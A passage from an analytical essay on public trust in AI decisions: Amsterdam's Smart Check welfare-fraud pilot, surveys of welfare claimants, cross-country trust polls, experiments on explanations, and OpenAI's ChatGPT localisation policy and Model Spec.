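The pilot most likely ran from April to August 2023, though sources differ on the dates. The Algorithm Register gives April to July, Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. According to the Pulitzer Center article, officials planned to begin in March. The first two sources are city documents, and both give April as the start. The city wrote its register entry before the pilot ended, so the July end date is less reliable. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

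The city and the journalists interpreted the results differently. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether it discriminated. The three newsrooms concluded that the model led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. They also found that the bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

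The accounts differ on what performance comparisons the city could make. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports says in its methodology that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the biases of the two. If so, "better than the old method" can only mean better than in an earlier period with different applicants. The journalists' figures have a weakness too. Privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

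On bias, the two readings are easier to reconcile, because a pilot of this size can show a gap without showing its cause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model wrongly flagged 64 of 800 men and 78 of 800 women. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the difference is only 14 people. A gap at least this large would appear by chance in roughly one pilot in five even if the model treated men and women alike. If wrong flags were more common, the same 22% gap would be less likely to be due to chance. De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have settled the question, but more applicants would have faced investigation in the meantime.

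The extra investigations are easier to explain than the reversed bias. They plausibly resulted from the training data, in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in practice. If half of the training cases were worth investigating but only 7% of new applications are, and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. A threshold that looks like "more likely than not" would then flag many people who have done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

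In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end in autumn 2024, but Lighthouse's account of its methods and the city's own history both give November 2023.) A city council committee discussed the evaluation in February 2024. (Openresearch.amsterdam gives the year as 2023, but that must be a slip because the pilot had not started by February 2023.) On 17 April 2024 the city council agreed with the alderman.

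The Participation Council no longer existed when the result came in. The city council had voted on 24 January to abolish it because it was not functioning properly, according to the explanatory note in the decision by the City of Amsterdam (2024).

### What a better explanation could have changed

A hypothetical example shows why the Council's figure of 3% matters so much. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applications are wrongful, and that a model catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 8% of the rest.

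| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrongful | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| rightful | about 78 | about 892 | 970 |
| total | about 96 | about 904 | 1,000 |

More than four out of five flagged people have done nothing wrong, even though the model wrongly flags only 8% of rightful applicants, because rightful applications far outnumber wrongful ones. For half of the flags to be right, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of rightful applicants while still catching 18 of the 30 wrongful applications. The city could reply that counting only fraud is too narrow, since an investigation may also be worthwhile when it finds an honest mistake. That is a fair point about a system meant to prevent debts, but it does not help the 78 flagged people whose applications contain no mistake.

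Even if the city clearly and accurately explained to each of those 78 people why the model had flagged them, they would still have to hand over their bank statements. This was the Council's second objection, and no explanation could have resolved it. The members understood that the model would process everyone's data to find a few wrongful applications, and they thought that finding so few did not justify it. Better accuracy or a gentler kind of investigation might have changed their minds.

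On the first objection, explanation helped the Council rather than the city. Council members could object to year of birth because the team had told them the model used it. Openresearch.amsterdam credits the team's clear presentation with letting them participate meaningfully. Removing the variable answered that complaint, but the tests found bias in a model that had no access to nationality or gender. Inputs that look neutral can together produce unequal treatment, and checking for it requires comparing the model's errors for each group, not just listing the inputs.

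The third objection was about transparency and democratic control. More openness could have met the first part, and the city did enter Smart Check in the public register and give journalists several versions of the model. But the register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment and better detection as advantages and omits the pilot's results. A better explanation could not have met the demand for democratic control, which was a demand for a say in the decision. The elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, shortly before it began. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member who could not vote on the pilot, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it.

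So Smart Check is good evidence that people can understand a system fairly well and still reject it. It doesn't show that they would reject a system that they understood and that also respected their values, because the Council thought Smart Check didn't respect theirs. No one measured how well the Council's members understood it. The Council also had at most 15 members, so surveys are a better guide to what claimants in general think.

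### The caseworkers it was meant to replace

The best argument for Smart Check is that the existing process was biased too. While developing the model, the city tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before introducing an algorithm. It found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to this process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds this hard to accept, because many of de Zwart's complaints about hidden and overlapping biases also apply to caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

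Bias is also easier to measure in a model. Amsterdam's city executive agreed in *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office, that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the city counted 301 complaints in three years about how the welfare department had treated people, but it did not sort them by type. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their subject. Nobody could work out from these records how often caseworkers wrongly suspect women. The city also wrote in the draft that a second official checks every decision and that staff can take a course on prejudice, but neither safeguard would reveal a bias that both officials share.

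People can criticize Smart Check without defending the caseworkers. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the paperwork that recipients face and its own distrust of them. The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros on Smart Check, plus 35,000 for Deloitte, and IJmker has wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. That system could use much of the same data, and anyone it flagged wrongly would get an offer of help they didn't need.

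The alderman's reason for stopping is harder to defend as a general rule. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, and that you can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If the city must be certain that a system won't discriminate before using it, no algorithm will meet a standard that Amsterdam's caseworkers have already failed to meet. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

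## What makes welfare claimants and the wider public trust AI decisions

Surveys can show whether welfare claimants elsewhere share the doubts of Amsterdam's Participation Council. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Two of their three surveys asked whether people would rather have a welfare claim decided by a public servant or by an AI program that was faster but wrongly refused more people. The answers measure willingness to accept a system's use, one part of public trust.

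### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

The first survey, in February 2022, had 987 American participants who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were claiming welfare. Participants read that public servants take eight weeks on average to decide a claim, and that the AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each of the 36 combinations of six speeds and six error levels, they marked a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

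On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. But in all 36 versions, claimants were less willing than others to let the AI decide. The gap averaged 5.9 points on the 100-point scale and ranged from 0.3 to 12.8.

The second survey, in September 2022, had 1,462 British participants, nearly half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Officials now took four weeks, while the AI program saved up to three weeks but made up to 20% more false rejections. People accepted 5 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Claimants were on average 5.7 points less willing than others to let the AI decide. When the program was as fast and accurate as the officials, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for the officials.

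A gap of about six points is small, and many individual claimants were probably more willing than many non-claimants. The paper gives no error rate for officials in these two surveys, so "5% more" could mean five more refusals in every hundred claims or a twentieth more refusals than before. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Claimants who use it are probably more comfortable with computers than most, so the real gap may be wider.

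The preprint *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) treats the results of its American survey as exploratory because the researchers did not register their plan in advance. They did register the British survey, but the gap between claimants and others was not among its three predictions. The similar result in a second country is therefore better evidence that the gap is real than the registration is.

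### What claimants object to

Claimants might be warier of AI because they are the ones its errors hurt. The third survey, in December 2024, offers a way to check this. The researchers asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between two AI programs 30 times. Participants read that public servants take 40 working days and wrongly refuse 30% of claims. The programs cut the wait by up to half and raised the chance of a wrongful refusal to as much as 45%.

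| Change in the program | Effect on claimants' choices | Effect on others' choices |
|---|---|---|
| half the waiting time | +11 points | +19 points |
| half as many wrongful refusals again | −58 points | −64 points |

The effects are changes in the probability that a participant chose the program. Both groups cared far more about errors than about speed. But contrary to the explanation, claimants reacted slightly less to errors than others did. They also cared much less about speed than others did, so a government that advertises quick decisions is offering them something they value less.

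Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Claimants may want to understand the decision or talk to a person, or they may expect any new system to treat them as suspects. The surveys cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because no survey varied how well people could understand the program.

### How an average hides the people affected

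Let *c* be the average answer among claimants, *n* the average among everyone else and *s* the share of claimants in the population. The average over the whole population is

*m* = *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *n*

The distance from this average to the claimants' view is (1 − *s*) × (*n* − *c*), and the distance to everyone else's view is *s* × (*n* − *c*). The smaller the group of claimants, the less their view affects the average. In the first survey *s* was 0.21 and the gap was 5.9 points, so the average was about 4.7 points from the claimants' view and 1.2 points from everyone else's. A government that designed its system around the average would mostly be following the views of people who will never use it.

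Asking other people to imagine being claimants does not accurately capture claimants' views. In the first survey, non-claimants who took a claimant's perspective overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 6.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 8.4). The real gap between the two groups was only 5.9 points, so these guesses did not reflect claimants' greater wariness at all and were about half a point higher than non-claimants' own answers.

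In the British survey, the researchers paid participants 3 pence for every guess that fell within five points of the other group's average, which could add up to 60 pence on top of a fee of £1.60. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 5.7, so they recognised only about a quarter of the gap. Those who had claimed other benefits or knew a claimant did not do detectably better. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were only 0.9 points too low, which could easily be chance. (In the American survey claimants were also wrong, by 4.8 points, so the contrast between the two groups was weaker there.)

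The guesses also help address a flaw in the design. Claimants were thinking about their own application, whereas non-claimants answering for themselves were thinking about someone else's, and this difference alone could have produced the gap. But in the first survey, non-claimants were no warier when the researchers told them to imagine that the application was theirs.

### A right of appeal

The researchers told some of the British participants that a claimant could appeal the AI's decision to a public servant. Participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on their preferences (standardised coefficient 0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). According to the Max Planck Society's press release on the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the information slightly increased trust. The paper does not support that claim, since the interval includes zero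 as well as a small positive effect.

The CJEU based the right to an explanation on the right to contest a decision. If being able to appeal doesn't make people more willing to accept AI, a letter that helps them appeal may not either. But participants had only read about the appeal, and they may reasonably have doubted that it would be quick or likely to succeed. Someone who has seen an official correct a mistake within a week might think differently. A right of appeal can also be worth having because it protects people, whether or not it changes anyone's opinion of AI.

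### Trust across countries

Surveys of the general public cover many more countries, but their questions are vaguer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles several. The market research company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and 54% said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The share ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. In the same survey, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said these products made them nervous. Many people must therefore have held both views.

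Survey results on trust depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is asked. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries which authorities they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the United States, 44% trusted their own government to do so, while in an Ipsos survey at about the same time, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly. Across all 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

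Neither question is about trust in AI itself. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG came closer to measuring this by asking people whether they relied on AI's output and were comfortable giving it information. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, and 53% of employees trusted AI at work. The figure was between 40% and 48% in most North American and European countries and much higher in India, China and Nigeria. But the survey was online, and its Nigerian participants were more urban and better educated than Nigeria's population.

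None of these surveys measured whether people understood a particular system. Still, intelligibility is unlikely to explain such large differences between countries, because people in many of them use the same chatbots, which are no easier to understand in one country than in another. Changes over time in the United States don't suggest a link with understanding either. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 45% of Americans said they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount" about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 21% of respondents to the same poll thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, virtually the same as before. Yet the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%.

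The Quinnipiac results show why use is a poor measure of trust. They come from telephone interviews with 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to EMARKETER's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026). AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago, found something similar in September. Daily use of chatbots had nearly doubled since 2024, from 6% to 11%, but 52% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good to society over the next decade, while 14% expected more good than harm.

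### Trust and local values

In the Melbourne and KPMG figures, Americans trust AI less than most, even though American companies built many of the most popular chatbots. This counts against the idea that a match with local values makes people trust AI. High trust in China also fits the local-values explanation, because China has its own chatbots. Americans may also doubt that AI companies share their values. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development.

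The best evidence for local values comes from the public relations firm Edelman (2026), which asked people how much they trusted global companies headquartered in various countries. In all eight countries where it compared trust in domestic and foreign companies, people trusted the domestic ones more. The difference was 31 points in Canada (75% against 44%), 29 in Germany and Japan, 16 in the United States and 7 in Brazil. Campaign Asia's *Foreign companies lose trust edge as APAC turns inward, Edelman finds* also reports a difference of 28 points in both Singapore and South Korea.

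These figures are about companies in general rather than AI. People may also prefer a domestic company because it employs their neighbours or because their own courts can punish it, and neither reason has much to do with moral values. To isolate the effect of values, a researcher would have to show people two versions of the same company's system that differed only in the values they followed.

### Other explanations for the differences

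Perhaps people who trust institutions in general extend that trust to their use of AI. Edelman's annual trust index averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. The 2026 edition is based on a survey of nearly 34,000 people in 28 countries. The table compares the Edelman (2026) scores for countries at the top and bottom of the index with the Ipsos figures, where both exist.

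| Country | Edelman's trust index | Trust in own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 74 | 65% |
| Indonesia | 73 | 76% |
| United States | 47 | 31% |
| South Korea | 46 | 46% |
| Spain | 45 | 55% |
| Germany | 44 | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 44 | 39% |
| France | 42 | 42% |
| Japan | 38 | 32% |

India and Indonesia have the highest general trust and the highest trust in their governments to regulate AI, as the explanation predicts. Among the other seven countries, the two measures are only weakly connected. The United States, for example, has the highest general trust of the seven but the lowest trust in its government to regulate AI. Both measures include trust in government, so they would be somewhat connected whatever people thought about AI.

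Expectations about jobs may also affect trust. In the Ipsos survey, 67% of Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs rather than create them, while most people in India and Mexico expected the opposite. Japan is an exception, because most people there expected new jobs but only 32% trusted the government to regulate AI. Edelman's chief executive, Richard Edelman, wrote about the firm's five-country poll (Edelman, 2025) and blamed unease about employment and "a lack of understanding of the benefits" to ordinary consumers. People could understand those benefits without knowing why a system made a particular decision.

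Censorship may also raise the trust figures in some countries. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in technology companies is around 30 points higher in China than in the United States, and links this to China's control of information. People who rarely hear about a technology's failures have less reason to distrust it, and some respondents may not feel free to criticise it.

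### Experiments on explanation and disclosure

Experiments are better than surveys at isolating the effect of an explanation, because the researcher decides who receives one. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis, 2025) combines the results of 90 studies and reports a moderate positive correlation, meaning that people tend to trust a system more when it comes with explanations. But this average doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust.

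An explanation may matter most to people who are disappointed with a result. In *How Much Information?*, René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course where students graded each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they also got a short explanation of the adjustment. Adding the raw grades and more detail about the calculation removed this benefit. Explanations made no difference to students who got the grade they expected. A refused welfare applicant is like the disappointed students, so a brief reason might help her more than surveys of the general public suggest. But the study was small, and a disappointing essay grade matters much less than a refused benefit.

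Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission test questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct, and people who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who got the advice without them.

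Trust can rise without any improvement in decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, people accept 68 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 72 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. They follow the system 86 times instead of 78, but still reach the correct answer only 78 times, because they accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones. A researcher who measured only how often people followed the system would conclude that the explanations had worked.

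Merely disclosing that AI was involved can reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments in which people judged professors, managers, investment funds and others who had used AI. Participants had less trust in those who disclosed this than in those who did not mention it. Yet 79% of people in the Ipsos survey wanted companies to be required to disclose their use of AI. People can reasonably want information that lowers their trust, but an institution that cares only about being trusted has a reason to withhold it.

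### Trusting the institution instead of the technology

On the institutional account, people trust institutions, regulators and track records, and need not understand the technology. Few people could evaluate a scoring model even if they had the time, so most consider who runs the system, who checks it and what happened to people who relied on it before. If this is right, a government that has treated claimants badly will not gain their trust by explaining its model.

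The British welfare survey gives this account some support. After seeing each version of the program, participants said whether their trust in the government would fall or rise if it adopted that version. The less willing they were to let the AI decide, the more they said their trust would fall, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among others. But participants answered the two questions one after the other and may have wanted to be consistent. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test how trust changes when a government discloses more or less about its system.

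*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment that presented different accounts of a welfare agency's use of AI. In one version, an AI system processed every welfare application and the savings went to benefits and support. Another version added that the agency had laid off many officials and now had to trust the AI even when its decisions seemed flawed or "non-transparent". Describing the efficiency gains raised trust, but describing the agency's dependence on the AI lowered it sharply. This suggests that people care whether an institution can still correct its system. However, the second version changed staffing, dependence and transparency together, so the experiment cannot show how much the lack of transparency mattered by itself.

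A good track record is not always enough to make people rely on AI alone either. The Quinnipiac pollsters asked who should evaluate a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human doctor. Only 3% chose the AI alone, while 81% wanted both. The 81% might be right, since a doctor could catch some of the AI's mistakes.

### Vaccines and genetically modified food

Vaccines fit the institutional account well. Most parents have their children vaccinated without being able to explain how a vaccine trains the immune system. In England, uptake of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04, after the doctor Andrew Wakefield wrongly linked it to autism. Uptake fell because some parents stopped believing the people who told them the vaccine was safe, not because they knew less about immunology than before.

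Better information may not overcome this kind of distrust. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan et al., 2014) tested several messages on 1,759 American parents. One explaining that there was no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism made parents less likely to believe in the link. But the parents most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate a future child. Later studies have found that such backfire effects are uncommon, so this study is better evidence that correcting a belief may not change a decision than that it makes things worse.

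Genetically modified food is harder for the institutional account to explain, because European regulators approved several modified crops as safe and many Europeans still refused to eat them. A defender of the account can reply that modified soya reached European shops in 1996, when people had good reason to doubt what officials told them about food. Earlier that year, in March, the British government had admitted a probable link between cattle disease and a fatal human brain disease, after years of assurances that British beef was safe.

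But knowledge seems to matter too. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) tested people's knowledge of science and found that it was lowest among the strongest opponents. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust scientists may learn more from them. The strongest opponents also thought they knew the most, so asking people whether they understand a technology, as many surveys about AI do, can give a very misleading answer.

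*Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk, 2018) found that opposition to such food fell by 19% in the US state of Vermont after it required labels, compared with the rest of the country. The labels may have reassured shoppers by letting them avoid the product, even though a label doesn't explain genetic modification. Welfare claimants usually have no such choice, so telling them that an algorithm will assess their claim may not reassure them in the same way.

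People who think understanding matters can reasonably reply that welfare decisions differ from vaccines. A vaccine is the same for everyone, so a trial on thousands of strangers gives a parent strong evidence about her own child. A welfare decision depends on one applicant's records, and a system that works well on average can still be wrong about her. Testing the system on thousands of past cases would not reveal an error in her file, such as a wrong count of her addresses, but she could spot it herself if the agency told her what information it had used.

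## Adapting ChatGPT to national laws and values

None of those surveys compared two versions of one company's AI system that followed different values. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has started to build such versions. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, published on 6 February 2026, sets out the company's policy on localisation, which means adapting a general model to the language, law and norms of one place.

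OpenAI writes that governments want to build AI with the company, not just get a chatbot translated into their language. An adapted ChatGPT may speak with a local accent, follow local law and reflect "cultural norms and values". The work is part of OpenAI for Countries, a programme that OpenAI wants to begin with ten projects.

OpenAI does not train a new model for each country, because that would cost too much. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reports for the news site Semafor that OpenAI instead gives the finished model some further training. The adapted version should therefore keep most of the global model's knowledge and skill but answer some questions differently. The policy includes no test results showing whether the adaptation reduces the model's general capability.

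### Estonian schools

The only example named in the policy is a pilot for students in Estonia. In *Estonia First to Welcome ChatGPT to Schools*, Johnson (2025) reported that students in the tenth and eleventh grades would start using ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, in September 2025. OpenAI called it the first time a government had given students across a whole country access to the product. By February 2026 the company was testing a localised version that followed Estonia's curricula and teaching methods.

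The project has since grown. Estonia's Ministry of Education now leads it through the AI Leap Foundation, according to OpenAI. The project reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in its first year, and OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to study how AI affects the learning of 20,000 students. The study may show whether the students learn more, but it isn't designed to measure whether they or their parents trust a localised chatbot more than the global one.

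Most of this adaptation is uncontroversial. Few parents will object if ChatGPT explains quadratic equations in the order the teacher does. History is more controversial, because a chatbot that follows the national curriculum also follows the state's choice of what to emphasise. About a quarter of Estonia's residents speak Russian as their first language, and some of their families remember the Soviet period differently from how schools teach it.

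### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI officials told him that the version was for the UAE government's use. He also reported that OpenAI would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and tell users when it did so. This matches the published policy.

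The more controversial details come from unnamed sources, who told Albergotti that the new version would accommodate the country's political outlook and restrictions on speech as well as its language. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This claim comes from a single source and does not show that OpenAI agreed. The two sides were still working out the details.

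G42 is tied to the government through its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the president's brother and the national security adviser. Albergotti also notes that MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to accommodate this client.

Later announcements leave it unclear whether the government's version is in use. The UAE is one of the first countries in OpenAI's education programme, but that is a different project. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, includes a note from October 2026 that one new model does not support "UAE inference residency", meaning that customers cannot choose to have it run on computers in the UAE. This option does not govern what a model may say about the monarchy.

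### What localisation may and may not change

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when the company announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The rules relevant to localisation were already in the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025).

The first layer is a set of red-line principles that apply to every deployment. OpenAI prohibits using its models for severe harms such as terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. It also prohibits using them to manipulate people, exclude people on a large scale or erode participation in civic life. It promises to protect people's privacy. The localisation policy explicitly applies these principles to projects with governments.

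OpenAI makes three further promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to reliable information that bears on their safety. They should be able to find out which important rules shape the model's answers and why. Localisation should never override any principle above the level of a "guideline".

To see what this last promise protects, one has to know how the Spec ranks instructions. If two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority:

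1. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation.
2. System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or groups of users.
3. Developer instructions come from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User instructions come from the person typing.
5. Guidelines are defaults that the model can drop when the context suggests it.

The Spec also contains defaults at the developer and user levels, which hold until someone with enough authority explicitly changes them. Tone and style are guidelines, so a local version may change them freely. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, so localisation should not change them. In the February policy, OpenAI promises that localisation cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented".

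But the Spec adds in brackets "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a local version may depart from otherwise binding principles if a country's law requires it. In such cases, the February policy requires ChatGPT to state in each affected response what type of information it has removed and why, without revealing that information. It must also identify anything it has added.

These layers seem to have changed little since October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for December 2025 and August 2026 list changes such as new rules for teenagers, but none concerning localisation. The October 2026 version reorganises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger thezvi compared this version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red-line principles unchanged and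 the order of authority essentially the same. The consumer promises and the legal exception both appeared under "Red-line principles" in the 2025 text, so they presumably remain.

Three of the changes to the Spec could still affect localisation. According to thezvi, the Spec now justifies root rules less by the need to prevent physical harm and more by the need to avoid "violating applicable laws", so a national law on speech may carry more weight than before. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a principle about following relevant social norms and removed most of its detailed style rules, because a model's way of answering should suit each user's preferences, language and culture. ChatGPT may therefore adapt to local norms even where no government has asked for it.

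### One question in three products

Suppose a country bans the promotion of homosexuality, an example Albergotti uses, and a student there asks for the main arguments for and against same-sex marriage. Elsewhere, ChatGPT might give four arguments on each side. If the law forbids the four arguments in favour, ChatGPT could remove them and leave the four against. The answer would then be legal but one-sided, which the promise about balance was meant to prevent. ChatGPT could instead withhold all eight, but that would remove four arguments the law allows. The policy doesn't determine which it should do.

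What OpenAI has promised the student depends on which product she is using.

| | Global ChatGPT | Localised ChatGPT for consumers | A government's own deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| red-line principles | apply | apply | apply |
| balance of facts | kept, unless the law requires otherwise | kept, unless the law requires otherwise | encouraged, but the government can instruct the model otherwise |
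| notice of what is missing and why | in every affected response | in every affected response | encouraged, not required |
| information that bears on her safety | promised | promised | encouraged, not required |

OpenAI's promise about safety-critical information matters if the student then asks where she can get help after a threat from a relative. Unlike the promise about localisation, it has no legal exception. Taken literally, this means OpenAI has promised her the information even if a local law forbids it. OpenAI has not explained what it would do if a government insisted that it comply.

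Neither known project belongs in the middle column, because ChatGPT Edu is a subscription for organisations and the UAE's version is for a government. The Spec encourages developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer promises but doesn't require them to, although OpenAI's separate usage policies still apply to them. The promises about balance and notice therefore protect people who use the global ChatGPT in Tallinn or Dubai, but they don't clearly protect Estonian students or Emirati officials who use the localised versions.

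OpenAI answers that anyone can get "a transparent experience" from its consumer products. This seems to be true in the UAE, since the global ChatGPT remains available there. But people have to suspect that something is missing before they look elsewhere, and they have no reason to suspect it if an answer leaves things out without a notice. A student whose school provides one chatbot may also never open another.

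OpenAI has a reasonable argument for allowing people to override objectivity. A debating coach may want only one side of a case, and a campaign group may want a chatbot that argues for its cause. OpenAI requires them to ask for this explicitly so that the change is transparent. But in a government's deployment, the government gives the instruction and somebody else reads the answer. The Spec acknowledges that users may be unaware of developers' instructions. If an official has written "follow the government's position on the monarchy", the reader may not know why the answer is slanted.

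Such an instruction could also cross a red line. If civil servants use the chatbot to draft statements and know that it gives the official position, it resembles a press office and is hard to call manipulative. The objection would be much stronger if the government offered the same chatbot to the public as a neutral source. OpenAI would have to judge where the line falls, and the policy does not provide for outside review of that judgement.

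### Whether a government speaks for its people's values

OpenAI's policy mostly treats local values as national values and relies on governments to say what they are. This is practical because governments can sign contracts, run school systems and state what the law requires. An elected government also has a better claim than a foreign company to speak for the public, and voters can remove it if they dislike how it has adapted the chatbot.

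The claim is much weaker in the UAE, where hereditary rulers govern and roughly nine out of ten residents are foreign nationals. A chatbot that followed the monarchy's political line would represent the state's views, but it might not represent the values of Emirati citizens, and it would represent those of Indian or Filipino workers in Dubai only by coincidence. Gabriel raised this difficulty when he denied that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how AI treats the people in it.

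Elections don't remove the difficulty, because a minority, such as Russian speakers in Estonia, can vote and still lose every argument about the history curriculum. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people about values directly, but the survey concerned the model's global defaults rather than any one country's version.

Obeying a country's law is different from reflecting its values. A company that operates in a country normally has to follow its laws, but it can do so without claiming that the public agrees with them. The notice that OpenAI promises attributes the omission to a legal requirement, so the student learns that her government forbids the arguments without being told that her community finds them offensive. If OpenAI instead described the omission as respect for local culture, it would be making a claim about the values of millions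 of people on their government's authority.

### What a notice lets people contest

A notice is clearly better than silent censorship, and it makes the adaptation partly intelligible. The student knows that the answer is incomplete, what kind of material is missing, and why. A dissident could collect such notices to show how far a law reaches.

The notice is less useful for contesting a particular omission. Laws against "promoting" something are usually vague, and a company that fears a fine has reason to remove more than a court would require. Suppose a judge would ban only one of the four arguments in favour of same-sex marriage, but ChatGPT removes all four. The notice would probably be the same either way, since it gives only the type of content removed. In the Austrian credit case, the CJEU wanted an authority or court to see what the company withheld and weigh both sides' interests.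 OpenAI's localisation policy has no equivalent step, so a user who thinks ChatGPT has cut too much would have to complain to the company or challenge the law.

Challenging the law may be dangerous. A member of a persecuted minority receives the notice only after asking the question, and in a government's own deployment she may not know who can read her question. OpenAI's red lines on persecution, surveillance and privacy should protect her, but she can't check that the government respects them. The policy also doesn't cover laws that forbid the notice itself. Under such a law, OpenAI would have to break the law, break its promise or withdraw the product.

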